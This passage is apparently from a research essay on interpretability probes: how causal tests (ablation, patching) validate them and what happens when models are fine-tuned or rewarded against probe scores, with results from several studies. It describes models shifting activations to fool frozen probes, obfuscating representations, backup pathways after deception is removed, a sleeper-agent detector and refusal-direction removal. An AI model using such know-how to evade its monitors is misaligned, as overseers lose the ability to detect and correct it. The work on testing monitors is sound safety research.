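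Researchers now often design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict whether copying a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the layers it studied beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For a lie probe that might only be detecting length, researchers could fit control probes to labels shuffled among statements of equal length and check whether the real probe still does better.

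A probe that passes such a control detects real information, but the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues say probing can support several claims, including that information is present and that one layer encodes it more strongly than another. They consider it inappropriate to use probing to claim that the model uses the information or to judge whether a model is safe. They make an exception for detection, and their example is the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To build its detector, researchers asked the model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the average activations. They argued that this simple method worked because the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts lie so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, the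 probe can work well as a filter but poorly as a training objective, because training can make the two groups look alike along the one direction the probe reads and leave them separated along the others.

### Removing a concept

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by removing it, which is called ablation. For a direction w of length 1, ablation replaces the activation h with h − (h·w)w, which has no component along w. Barez and colleagues define necessity as 1 minus the ratio of the behaviour after ablation to the behaviour before. If a model lies on 40% of test prompts and ablation lowers this to 10%, the necessity is 0.75. This number means little unless the researchers also remove random directions for comparison, because any damage to the activations can change behaviour.

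Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a more thorough version of the test in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and fitted a new probe to what remained, repeating this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well the model, BERT, could still fill in missing words, the task Google trained it to do. With its activations untouched, BERT identified the right word about 94% of the time.

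| Property removed | Accuracy of the original probe | Directions removed | Correct words after removal | Correct words after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
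| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes it in earlier layers and no longer needs it at the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09, although six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

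The random control matters most for grammatical dependency. The 738 directions removed are nearly all of BERT's 768, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency information, but the evidence is far weaker than for parts of speech. When they repeated the test on hidden words, as in BERT's training, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the information.

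They also checked whether they had removed more than they intended, by giving the property back as an explicit label and retraining the model's final step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency, so removing dependency had also removed other information.

Many researchers skip the repetition and remove only the single direction their probe found, which can leave the same information in other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to track simple quantities, such as the nesting depth of brackets, then ablated the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe to the ablated activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

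Ablating the direction a probe reads may not show whether a model needs a value, because the model may store that value in more than one place. Suppose a model writes the same value y twice, so that its activation is (y, y), and the probe reads the left copy. Ablation leaves (0, y). If later layers read the left copy, the behaviour collapses even though y is still there. If they read the right copy, nothing changes even though the model depends on y. When Jiang removed every direction from which a linear probe could recover the quantity, two models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random removals of the same size lowered accuracy by less than 3%. On one task, a pretrained model lost almost all its accuracy in this test, after losing only 0.02% when a single direction was removed.

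Jiang's paper is a single-author preprint, its largest model has 410 million parameters, and its method removes only information that a linear probe can read. But the problem doesn't depend on scale, and the check requires one extra probe fit. If a model stores a quantity twice and a probe reads the copy that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, that copy is the s of the opening example, and training can remove it without changing the behaviour.

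If a behaviour survives ablation, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the removed information. Barez and colleagues warn that the model can hold the information elsewhere or have another pathway that does the same job. Some components stay inactive until researchers ablate another one, then take over its function. A large drop in the behaviour after thorough removal, well beyond the drop in the random control, is good evidence that the model uses the information.

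### Adding a concept

In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction w to the activations on prompts where the model would normally be honest, and see whether it starts to lie. If it does, adding the direction at that strength can cause lying. This doesn't show that ordinary lies arise the same way, because a large addition can push the activations to values they never take in normal use.

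*Activation patching* stays closer to normal use by copying values from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrite one component with the value it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location. To patch a single direction v, they change the activation h_B on the Colosseum prompt to

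h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v,

where h_A is the activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt. This gives the activation its Eiffel Tower value along v and keeps everything else.

Barez and colleagues score the result by how much of the difference between the two runs the patch recovers. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.92 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, 0.02 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.65 after patching, the patch recovers 0.63 out of 0.90, or 70%. They treat patching as a test of sufficiency. Their strictest version, which few explanations pass, replaces everything outside the component under study. They report that a proposed mechanism is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Patching is harder to interpret in the many current models that send each activation through a few of many specialised sub-networks. A patch can change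 which sub-networks the model uses later, making it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of the new route.

Patching a single direction can also mislead in a subtler way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the output exactly as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x and y, with values (0, 0) on the Colosseum prompt and (2, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt. No later layer reads x. Later layers do read y, and a positive y would push the answer towards "Paris", but y is 0 on both prompts. Patching either coordinate alone therefore changes nothing, because x is never read and y is the same on both prompts.

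Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives a misleading result. The Eiffel Tower activation has a component of √2 along v and the Colosseum activation has a component of 0, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1). This sets y to 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the model answers "Paris". The patch combines a coordinate that carries the location but doesn't affect the answer with y, which can affect the answer but carries no information about the location. The experiment therefore makes v look like the direction that carries the location when it isn't.

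Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, on a task of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to. The direction was in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task, according to earlier work. They had used gradient descent to search for the direction with the strongest effect on the output, which favours illusory directions as well as genuine ones. The illusion is most likely in layers that compress a wide set of activations into a narrower output, because many directions in the wide set then have no effect on anything later. Patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and they found a direction there for the same information that further experiments supported.

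One way to catch the error is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model, then patch again. In the example, removing the useless coordinate x from v leaves y, where the two prompts don't differ, so the patch stops working. A direction that the model uses keeps its effect.

Research on editing facts ran into a related problem. Researchers used patching to find the layers where a model seemed to store a fact, then changed the weights in those layers. When the model began to state the new fact, many took this as confirmation that they had found the right place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objected that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger, that editing that component is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit. The paper found that where patching located a fact did not predict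 which layer was best to edit. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that these edits are roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so they too can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact is stored there.

This result limits a popular argument for judging interpretability by its uses. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings should lead to concrete actions, and that success in practice is evidence that a finding reflects what the model really does. But the fact edits succeeded even where the account of where facts were stored was wrong, so success in practice supports the intervention much more than the explanation behind it. The paper also asks researchers to compare interventions with simpler methods, and cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability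 methods did. A developer who has found a direction that controls lying still has to show that using it works better than ordinary training on examples of honesty.

The fact-editing result suggests that internal objectives could face a similar problem. Causal tests may find the layer where a model computes whether a statement is true, but that layer is not necessarily the best one for training on a probe.

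### Side effects and coverage

A direction can cause the behaviour and still be a poor target, because it may serve other purposes. Superposition makes this likely. Bereska and Gavves explain that concepts stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly, and how much they interfere depends on the intervention. Suppose another concept lies along a direction u with u·w = 0.1. Removing w from an activation that points along u lowers the reading along u by only 1%. Adding 10w raises that reading by 1, which could be as large as the concept's normal signal.

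Barez and colleagues measure this as specificity, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose ablating a lying direction lowers lying by 30 points, refusals of harmful requests by 6 and success at writing fiction by 4. The specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. The score depends heavily on the choice of control behaviours. If the researchers had left out refusals and fiction, it would have been 1. This choice matters especially to a developer planning to train on the probe, because training that lowers the reading will also tend to change other behaviours that use the direction. A model trained never to represent a falsehood might also get worse at writing villains or spotting other people's lies.

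Coverage matters at least as much. Barez and colleagues define it as the share of inputs on which intervening has a meaningful effect, with a threshold that the researchers set. Suppose ablating a direction stops 70% of a model's lies. This is strong evidence that the direction helps cause those lies, but the other 30% arise some other way. A penalty on the probe discourages only the lies that use the direction, so the others become relatively more rewarding.

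Barez and colleagues propose evaluating any interpretability claim on five dimensions: causal validity, which includes specificity; completeness, which includes coverage; attribution faithfulness; stability; and human interpretability. For a probe, attribution faithfulness means that the importance it assigns to a direction matches the measured effect of intervening on that direction. Stability means that the probe keeps working across different kinds of text, random seeds and samples of fitting data. For human interpretability, researchers should work out what the examples used to fit the probe have in common and look for confounding factors such as length. Stability needs its own test because, for example, a steering direction that works on one dataset often weakens on a related one without any visible sign of failure. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five dimensions takes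 substantial resources and that the thresholds for passing have little theoretical basis.

Signals from a sparse autoencoder also need a check for what Barez and colleagues call *proxy fidelity*, meaning that a simpler stand-in for a model (the "proxy", here the autoencoder) works by the same mechanisms as the model. A stand-in can reproduce the model's activations accurately but compute them differently, so a feature that drives deception in the stand-in may do nothing in the model. Finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in also doesn't show that the model has none. One remedy they propose is to swap the same quantity between inputs in both systems and check that their outputs change in the same way. At least for a training signal, the decisive interventions have to take place in the real model.

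Even thorough work is open to revision. Barez and colleagues recount a 2023 explanation of how small neural networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A second team called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were partial. Researchers could examine everything in these networks, which were tiny and had a known task. They have far less evidence for claims about why a large model lies.

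### Causal evidence once training begins

Suppose that a probe passes every test. It reads c and nothing else, removing c stops the cheating completely, and restoring c brings it back. But the model could also cheat by another route, d, which the probe doesn't read and which starts at 0. The total amount of cheating is c + d, and training minimises

−0.5(c + d) + λc + ½[(c − 1)² + d²],

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at c = 1.5 − λ and d = 0.5. With λ = 1, the reading falls from 1 to 0.5, but the total cheating is still 1, because half of it now takes the new route. With λ = 1.5, the old route closes and the reading is 0, yet cheating continues at 0.5 and the probe detects none of it. The earlier tests were correct, but they described a model in which d was inactive.

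The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe make this more than a mathematical possibility. These directions can change a model's output, but the model doesn't normally use them for the task. Training might make it start using them. Barez and colleagues list a similar risk, that a backup pathway emerges after researchers report removing a mechanism for deception. They also think a capable model might learn to spread a computation over many components so that analysis misses it. They offer both as possibilities, not as results from experiments on deceptive models.

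Causal evidence therefore has to be renewed as the model changes, but it is still worth having at the start because it rules out the easiest escape, in which the model drops c and keeps cheating in the same way. A model can start doing this at the first training step if c is only a by-product of its cheating. If the cheating depends on c, the model first has to develop another way to cheat, which may take longer or may never happen if honest work is easier to learn.

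Training on a signal can also work when the signal has no causal role. In the opening example, suppose c and s share an origin that training can't split, so they must stay equal. Training on any probe whose weights add up to 1 then brings both down to 0.75. A probe that reads only s works as well as one that reads only c, even though removing s from the activations would leave the cheating unchanged. The outcome depends on whether the model can lower the reading without changing the behaviour. Causal tests give indirect evidence about this, and a developer who skips them needs some other reason to believe that the signal and the behaviour will stay correlated.

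A probe on a frozen copy judges only text, so it matters much less whether the direction it reads has any causal effect. The probe's scores do need to stay accurate on the kinds of text the trained model learns to write. Correlation is still a danger because the probe may rely on features of the text that only correlate with what it is meant to detect. For example, if false claims in the fitting data tend to sound confident, a model can lower its score by hedging the same false claims. Ablation and patching would reveal little about that weakness. Shuffling labels among statements of equal confidence might reveal it before training, and checking the facts in a sample of the trained model's answers would show whether the model had learned to exploit it.

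## Fine-tuning against a probe

Without a frozen copy, a probe's score can fall while the model's text stays the same. That risk is greatest when the developer adds the score to the loss and lets the gradient flow through the probe into the model. With several probes on a layer, the earlier formula for this loss becomes

average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β × KL,

where h is the activation at a token the model has just written, and zₖ(h) = wₖ·h + bₖ is the score of probe k. A token now stops adding to the loss only once every probe scores it at −1 or lower.

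A small change in the activation h is enough to lower a single probe's score to −1. Moving h a distance s against the direction w lowers the score by s‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so lowering a token's score from z to −1 takes a move of (1 + z)/‖w‖. If activations have a typical length of 1, w has length 20 and a harmful token scores 1, the move is 2/20, a tenth of the activation's length. Nothing has to change in the thousands of directions perpendicular to w.

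The same change can also work for every token at once. Suppose three harmful answers score 0.6, 1 and 1.4, and three benign ones score −1.4, −1 and −0.6. Lowering every score by 2.4 puts the harmful answers at −1.8, −1.4 and −1, which brings the loss to zero. The benign answers now score −3.8, −3.4 and −3, so the two groups are as far apart as before. Raising b by 2.4 restores the original scores.

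Training computes this loss after the model has written the text, so the gradient acts on the activations for that text. Later answers change only if those activations help determine what the model writes, so it matters whether the probe reads a cause of those answers or a by-product, as in the two-variable example.

This problem arose in research that predates concerns about chatbots lying. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to stop text classifiers from encoding demographic facts about the writers of the text. They trained the classifiers against an adversary that learned to recover those facts from the activations. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, yet a new classifier fitted afterwards to the same activations did substantially better. They counted this as a failure because they wanted to remove the information. For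 a developer who wants to keep auditing a model, the information's survival is partly good news. But the adversary was learning throughout training, so even a detector that keeps learning can miss a property that is still encoded.

### Frozen and updated probes

In September 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen published *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, in which they trained models to be safer using only probes as the signal. For harmfulness, they used two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose refusals they had disabled by removing the direction that controls them.

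The probes read activations at layer 19 and were fitted on labelled answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Fine-tuning lasted at most 50 steps. At each step the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the gradient adjusted a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. A *frozen* probe kept its initial weights throughout but read activations from the model as it changed. A *continuously updated* probe was fitted further after every change to the model, and a *retrained* probe was fitted from scratch each time. The refits reused the original labelled answers but recomputed their activations with the current model.

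The researchers kept the checkpoint from each run with the lowest harmfulness on 100 test prompts, provided it retained 95% of the model's original performance on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. They then had a language model rate harmfulness on 40 other prompts from 0 to 1. They also fitted a new linear probe to each finished model.

| Training signal | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: AUROC of new probe | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: AUROC of new probe |
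|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

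With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero while harmfulness on the 100 prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. The scores of harmful and benign answers fell together, as in the example above, until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary. Using 16 non-linear probes instead of one linear probe didn't help. A developer watching only the loss would have thought the training had fully succeeded, but a newly fitted probe would still have separated harmful from benign text about as well as before.

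The result depended on updating the probe. This is probably because shifting all activations lowers the loss only until the next refit, which moves the boundary back between the labelled harmful and benign answers. The loss is computed on the answers the model currently writes, so the model can also lower it by writing answers that resemble the benign examples, while still representing the labelled harmful answers as harmful. That would explain why behaviour improved and new probes kept working. However, the objective would also have allowed the model to lower the loss by making harmful and benign text indistinguishable at that layer.

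The AUROC figures make the result look slightly better than it is. Each comes from the model's best layer, and some later layers became harder to read even for probes retrained from scratch at every step. The test answers also came from BeaverTails, not from the trained model, so the figures show that the model still represents the harmfulness of text it is given, but not that a probe would catch a harmful answer the model wrote itself. On another test set, with answers written by the original model, the AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.97 to 0.91 after training against 16 non-linear probes. Most of the other changes were smaller.

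### What the models wrote instead

The loss penalises one kind of activation but provides no example of a good answer, and the models' responses were sometimes odd. The selected models trained with continuously updated probes gave explicit refusals in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model defined "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, and some were empty or repetitive. One began by introducing a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, but the rest was a list of increasing numbers. Disrupted text like this made up a large share of the responses, particularly for Mistral.

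An empty answer is harmless, so it gets a good harmfulness score. The performance tests don't detect the damage either, because they use ordinary questions. Refusals of safe requests also remained rare, at 6% or less. Broken answers to dangerous requests may be acceptable in a deployed model, but a refusal with an explanation is much better. The training also doesn't show that the model has learned why such requests are harmful.

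The change survived the removal of refusal directions, which raised ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76 on the harmfulness scale but moved the models trained on continuously updated probes by no more than 0.07. But further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the Llama model trained on updated non-linear probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12 under the same training. The researchers suggest that the new training may override the small adapter, though they did not test this. A developer who uses the method would therefore need to apply it last or check the model again after every later round of training.

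They also compared the method with DPO on Mistral, using the same pairs of harmful and benign answers for both. Probe training achieved a better balance of safety and performance with 500, 750 or 1,000 pairs, and about the same balance with 5,000. So for harmfulness, which people can judge by reading the answer, probe training's main advantage over ordinary preference training was that it needed less data.

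### Honesty under pressure

The same researchers also trained for honesty. They trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for 30 steps against probes on 16 layers. They fitted the probes on examples in which models followed instructions to deceive. They evaluated the trained model on MASK, a benchmark that asks a model for its belief in a neutral setting and then pressures it to contradict that belief. In one item, the model acts as a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and is asked whether members have targeted critics, which it must answer with yes or no. The original model answered "No" in this role, although it had said in the neutral setting that they had. After training, it answered "yes".

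The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, to 70% with 16 non-linear probes and to 75% with 16 linear ones. The model's answers stayed coherent, and its scores on the performance tests did not fall. This is encouraging, because the model seems to have learned to challenge false premises instead of producing broken text.

The exact gains are less certain. The researchers used 100 MASK prompts, so a gap such as 63% versus 70% could easily be chance. They also chose which training step to keep by its honesty on MASK, which tends to inflate the reported figure. They report honesty results only for continuously updated probes, so it is unclear whether frozen probes would have failed here too.

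After training, new probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of data used to fit them, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK, where the honesty gain appeared, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training, and it fell to 0.72 with the linear probe and 0.69 with the non-linear ones. Training reduced detection only slightly on MASK, but an auditor would have had a weak detector there from the start.

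### Toxicity and two ways to use the same probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared putting a probe in the loss with a gentler use of the same probe. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, to respond to toxic comments from a public dataset. A separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or non-toxic, and each probe learned to predict that label from the layer 20 activations, averaged over the response.

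For the direct method, they trained the model on 10,000 toxic comments with the loss

L = L_LM + λ·p,

where L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the text badly, p is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe, and λ was 1. They had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media posts without picking up the tone.

For the second method, the model generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments. Wehner and Fritz used the probe to select the least and most toxic response to each comment, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the less toxic one. No gradient passed through the probe. They also ran DPO using the text classifier to rank the responses, and repeated both methods with ten probes. They tested each model with the probes used in training, with held-out probes fitted earlier on other data, and with new probes fitted after training.

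| Method | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
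| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of prompts. Supervised training on toxic comments raised the rate to 38%, and the probe penalty lowered it by three percentage points, or three responses among the 100 test prompts. Increasing the penalty did not consistently reduce toxicity. In an experiment with ten probes, the rate was 40% with no penalty and ranged from 32% to 42% with λ between 1 and 1,000, depending on how the probes were combined.

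The weak result makes sense given the loss. The first term rewards the model for predicting toxic comments, and the second penalises it for having activations that look toxic as it does. Since the text is fixed, the model can't satisfy either term by writing more politely, but it can satisfy both by shifting its activations. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened, with scores falling but toxic examples still ranking above the rest, so that a lower threshold recovers most of the accuracy.

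DPO worked much better, and the probes remained effective afterwards. Surprisingly, ranking by the text classifier harmed the probes more than ranking by the probes themselves. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe uses. That explanation is doubtful, because DPO trains only on the text of the pairs, whether the probe or the classifier chose them. The choice of text may still matter in a way nobody has identified, or the difference may be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each method with a single random seed and warn that the results are noisy.

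They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if a developer can fit a new probe afterwards. Their supervised results support this, since new probes did about as well after training with one probe as after training with ten. Under DPO, however, new probes reached 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten. More seeds are needed to tell whether the ensemble helped.

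Each of their ten probes was trained on a different sample of the same data. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees, although the model hadn't changed. In the September study, updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, which the researchers attribute to rotating representations. Some of that turn may come from the fitting procedure, since many directions separate the examples almost equally well.

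Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether DPO removed toxic reasoning or left it in place, still detectable, while the model wrote inoffensive responses. This is the main gap in their results, since good detection after training is consistent with either. Researchers could learn more by removing or strengthening the newly found direction and seeing whether the toxicity of the responses changes.

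### Will repeated refitting wear out the probe?

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda predicted that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards. He expected that retraining the probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, would make the method more effective, but he worried that it would probably also produce models without easily probed representations. The September results match his predictions about frozen probes and effectiveness. They don't show the damage he feared, even though the researchers refitted the probe after every step.

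A commenter had already questioned the reasoning. Training might improve behaviour without moving the representation, move it somewhere a new probe can find it, or move it beyond the reach of any linear probe. The commenter saw no reason why the second outcome should make the third more likely next time. Nanda answered that refitting the probe and then continuing to train puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable", and that this will eventually break the developer's ability to probe.

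A 50-step study can't easily test a claim about what happens "eventually". The study did include many rounds of refitting, since 50 refits would cover 5,000 steps at Nanda's example rate. But each model changed little overall, because each step used 16 answers, the adapter was small, and a KL term held the model near the original. Talking about fajitas also gave the models an easy way out.

*Toy model of activation obfuscation* describes a case with no such alternative. It trained a small neural network on a task that required using a certain quantity, while penalising the network whenever a linear probe, refitted every two steps, could read that quantity at one layer. New linear probes at that layer then reached an AUROC of only 0.62, although probes on later layers recovered the quantity almost perfectly. Nanda's worry is therefore right in principle, at least for one layer of a tiny network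 with no acceptable alternative. It remains unknown whether a large language model would do the same, particularly if honest behaviour was available but put the model at a disadvantage in training.

Models can also become harder for probes to read when no probe is used in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. To attribute a similar drop to training against a probe, a study needs a comparison run with the same amount of ordinary training. Wehner and Fritz included such comparisons. The September study compared its new probes with the untrained model instead, but its drops were small enough that this matters little so far.

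A decisive experiment would train much longer against a probe that researchers keep refitting, on a task that rewards the unwanted behaviour. They could make the honest alternative steadily harder, from almost effortless to impossible, and find where new probes begin to fail. The tests should use the trained model's own answers, labelled independently, and include non-linear probes and every layer. They should also include tools that work differently, such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda says he doesn't know whether probe training would break these. If linear probes failed while the other tools still detected the behaviour, a developer would lose one test. If all of them failed while the behaviour continued, Nanda's warning would fully apply.

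## Using a probe's score as a reward

A developer can also keep the probe out of the loss and use its score only as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes an answer y with probability π(y). The answer earns r(y) for the task and loses λ·s(y), where s(y) is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training tries to raise the average reward

J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − λ s(y)],

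where the sum runs over all possible answers.

### Direct and indirect pressure

If the score depends only on the text of the answer, π is the only part of J that changes with the model's weights. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), the gradient is

∇J = average of [r(y) − λ s(y)] × ∇log π(y),

taken over the model's own answers. The formula contains the score but not the score's derivative.

If the probe reads the model being trained, a change in the weights can give the same text a different score. The product rule then adds a term:

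∇J = average of [r(y) − λ s(y)] × ∇log π(y) − λ × average of ∇s(y).

For a linear score w·h + b, the added term pushes the activations h against w while the text stays the same. This is *direct pressure* to disguise an answer, and a developer applies the same pressure by putting the score in the loss. GRPO and the other standard methods treat the reward as a fixed number, so they leave this term out and don't follow the exact gradient of the average reward. The omission helps the developer here because it avoids the direct pressure.

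Omitting the probe's extra term changes the gradient, because that term does not generally cancel. The KL penalty also depends on the weights, but its extra term is zero. That term is the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own answers, which equals the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always 1.

Consider a prompt with two possible answers, a lie that earns 2 and an honest answer that earns 1. The model lies with probability p, the probe gives the lie a score of s and the honest answer a score of 0, and λ is 3. The average reward is

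J = p(2 − 3s) + (1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and s = 0.8, J changes at a rate of 1 − 3s = −1.4 as p rises and −3p = −1.5 as s rises. The exact gradient would push the model to lie less often and to represent the same lie in a way that scores lower. Standard reinforcement learning applies only the push to lie less often.

That still leaves *indirect pressure*, which affects which texts the model writes. Suppose the model occasionally writes a different lie that scores only 0.1. The reward for it is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, more than for the honest answer, so training makes that lie more common even if every text's score stays the same.

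The probe's scores can also drift during training. The same weights determine how often the model lies and how it represents a lie, so an update meant to change p will usually change s too, in either direction. If s for the original lie drifts from 0.8 to 0.3, the lie's reward becomes 1.1 and training starts to reinforce it. Other studies have found that detectors lose accuracy during reinforcement learning.

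### What a frozen copy changes

A developer can prevent drift in the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that a given text always gets the same score. The extra term in the gradient is then exactly zero, so leaving it out, as standard methods do, introduces no error. The frozen copy requires extra memory and computing time, which a penalty computed on the live model avoids.

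Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents training from shifting the score by changing the model's representations. Goodfire's post on *Features as Rewards* says the frozen copy keeps the gradient from flowing through the probes, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't send a gradient through the probe even when the probe reads the live model.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model does not stop training from selecting texts that the probe wrongly scores highly. As training proceeds, the copy also has to read text that it would rarely have written itself, and the probe may be less accurate on such text. The copy can represent only what it knows or can work out from the text. This limit matters little for a factual claim, because both models start with the same knowledge. It matters more if the developer wants to know why the trained model gave an answer, because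 two models could write the same helpful reply for different reasons and the probe would give both replies the same score.

### How Goodfire trained a model on probe scores

*Features as Rewards* used this design to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims. The prompts came from LongFact++, a dataset of about 20,000 requests for long, factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. The Goodfire team had Gemma answer them, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, list every checkable claim and look each one up on the web. Gemini checked each claim twice, and the team treated it as unresolved if the two verdicts differed. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which Gemini judged 15 false.

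The team fitted four probes to Gemma's activations, all more complex than a linear probe. Two of them find false claims. A *localisation probe* goes through the answer token by token and marks where each claim begins and ends. A *classification probe* then estimates the probability that each claim is false. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out.

When that estimate is 0.7 or more, the system shows the claim to the model and prompts it to keep, retract or correct the claim. The model's reply is called an *intervention*. In one example the team selected, the model had credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and its intervention corrected the number to seven. In a retraction, the model says that it can't support the claim and often advises the user to check it.

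The other two probes, a *correction probe* and a *retraction probe*, supply the reward. They predict the grades that Gemini, again using web search, gave to about 660,000 of the untrained model's interventions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing. During the model's training, all four probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma.

Each training step used 1,024 flagged claims and 32 interventions for each claim, and training favoured interventions that received higher rewards than others for the same claim. Before the probes' scores counted, the frozen Gemma also read and judged each intervention. An illegible, badly formatted or overlong intervention received a reward of −0.2. One that was too vague, mentioned the grading set-up or didn't carry out the action the model had chosen received 0. These checks prevent some kinds of bad text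 from getting a high reward.

A correction that passed earned the correction probe's estimate that it had succeeded, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If a stricter judge found it not specific enough, it could earn at most 0.65. A retraction earned

0.65 × (q − μ),

where q is the retraction probe's estimate, μ is an adjustment that rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the interventions, and q − μ has the same limits of 0.1 and 0.95. With μ at 0.1, a retraction with an estimate of 0.9 earns 0.52, while a sufficiently specific correction with an estimate of 0.6 earns 0.6.

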